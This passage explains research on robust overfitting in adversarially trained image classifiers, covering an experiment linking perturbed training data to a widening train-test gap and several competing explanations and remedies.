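He also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on this theory. He took networks from different stages of adversarial training, used each one to alter the data, and trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way. The later the stage, the worse the new network did on altered images it had not seen. This decline closely tracked the growth of the robust train-test gap. So the attack seems to produce images that are harder to learn from as training goes on, although this correlation can't prove that they cause the overfitting.

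Other researchers attribute robust overfitting to sharp minima of the training loss, or to alterations that change what an image shows so that its label becomes wrong. Some of the explanations contradict each other. One blames fitting the examples with a high adversarial loss, and another blames fitting the examples with a low adversarial loss. Tian notes that the remedies based on these ideas reduce the robust test error by only a few percent, which suggests several causes. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among adversarially trained networks, modelled on binomial bagging, might reduce robust overfitting, but leave the question open.
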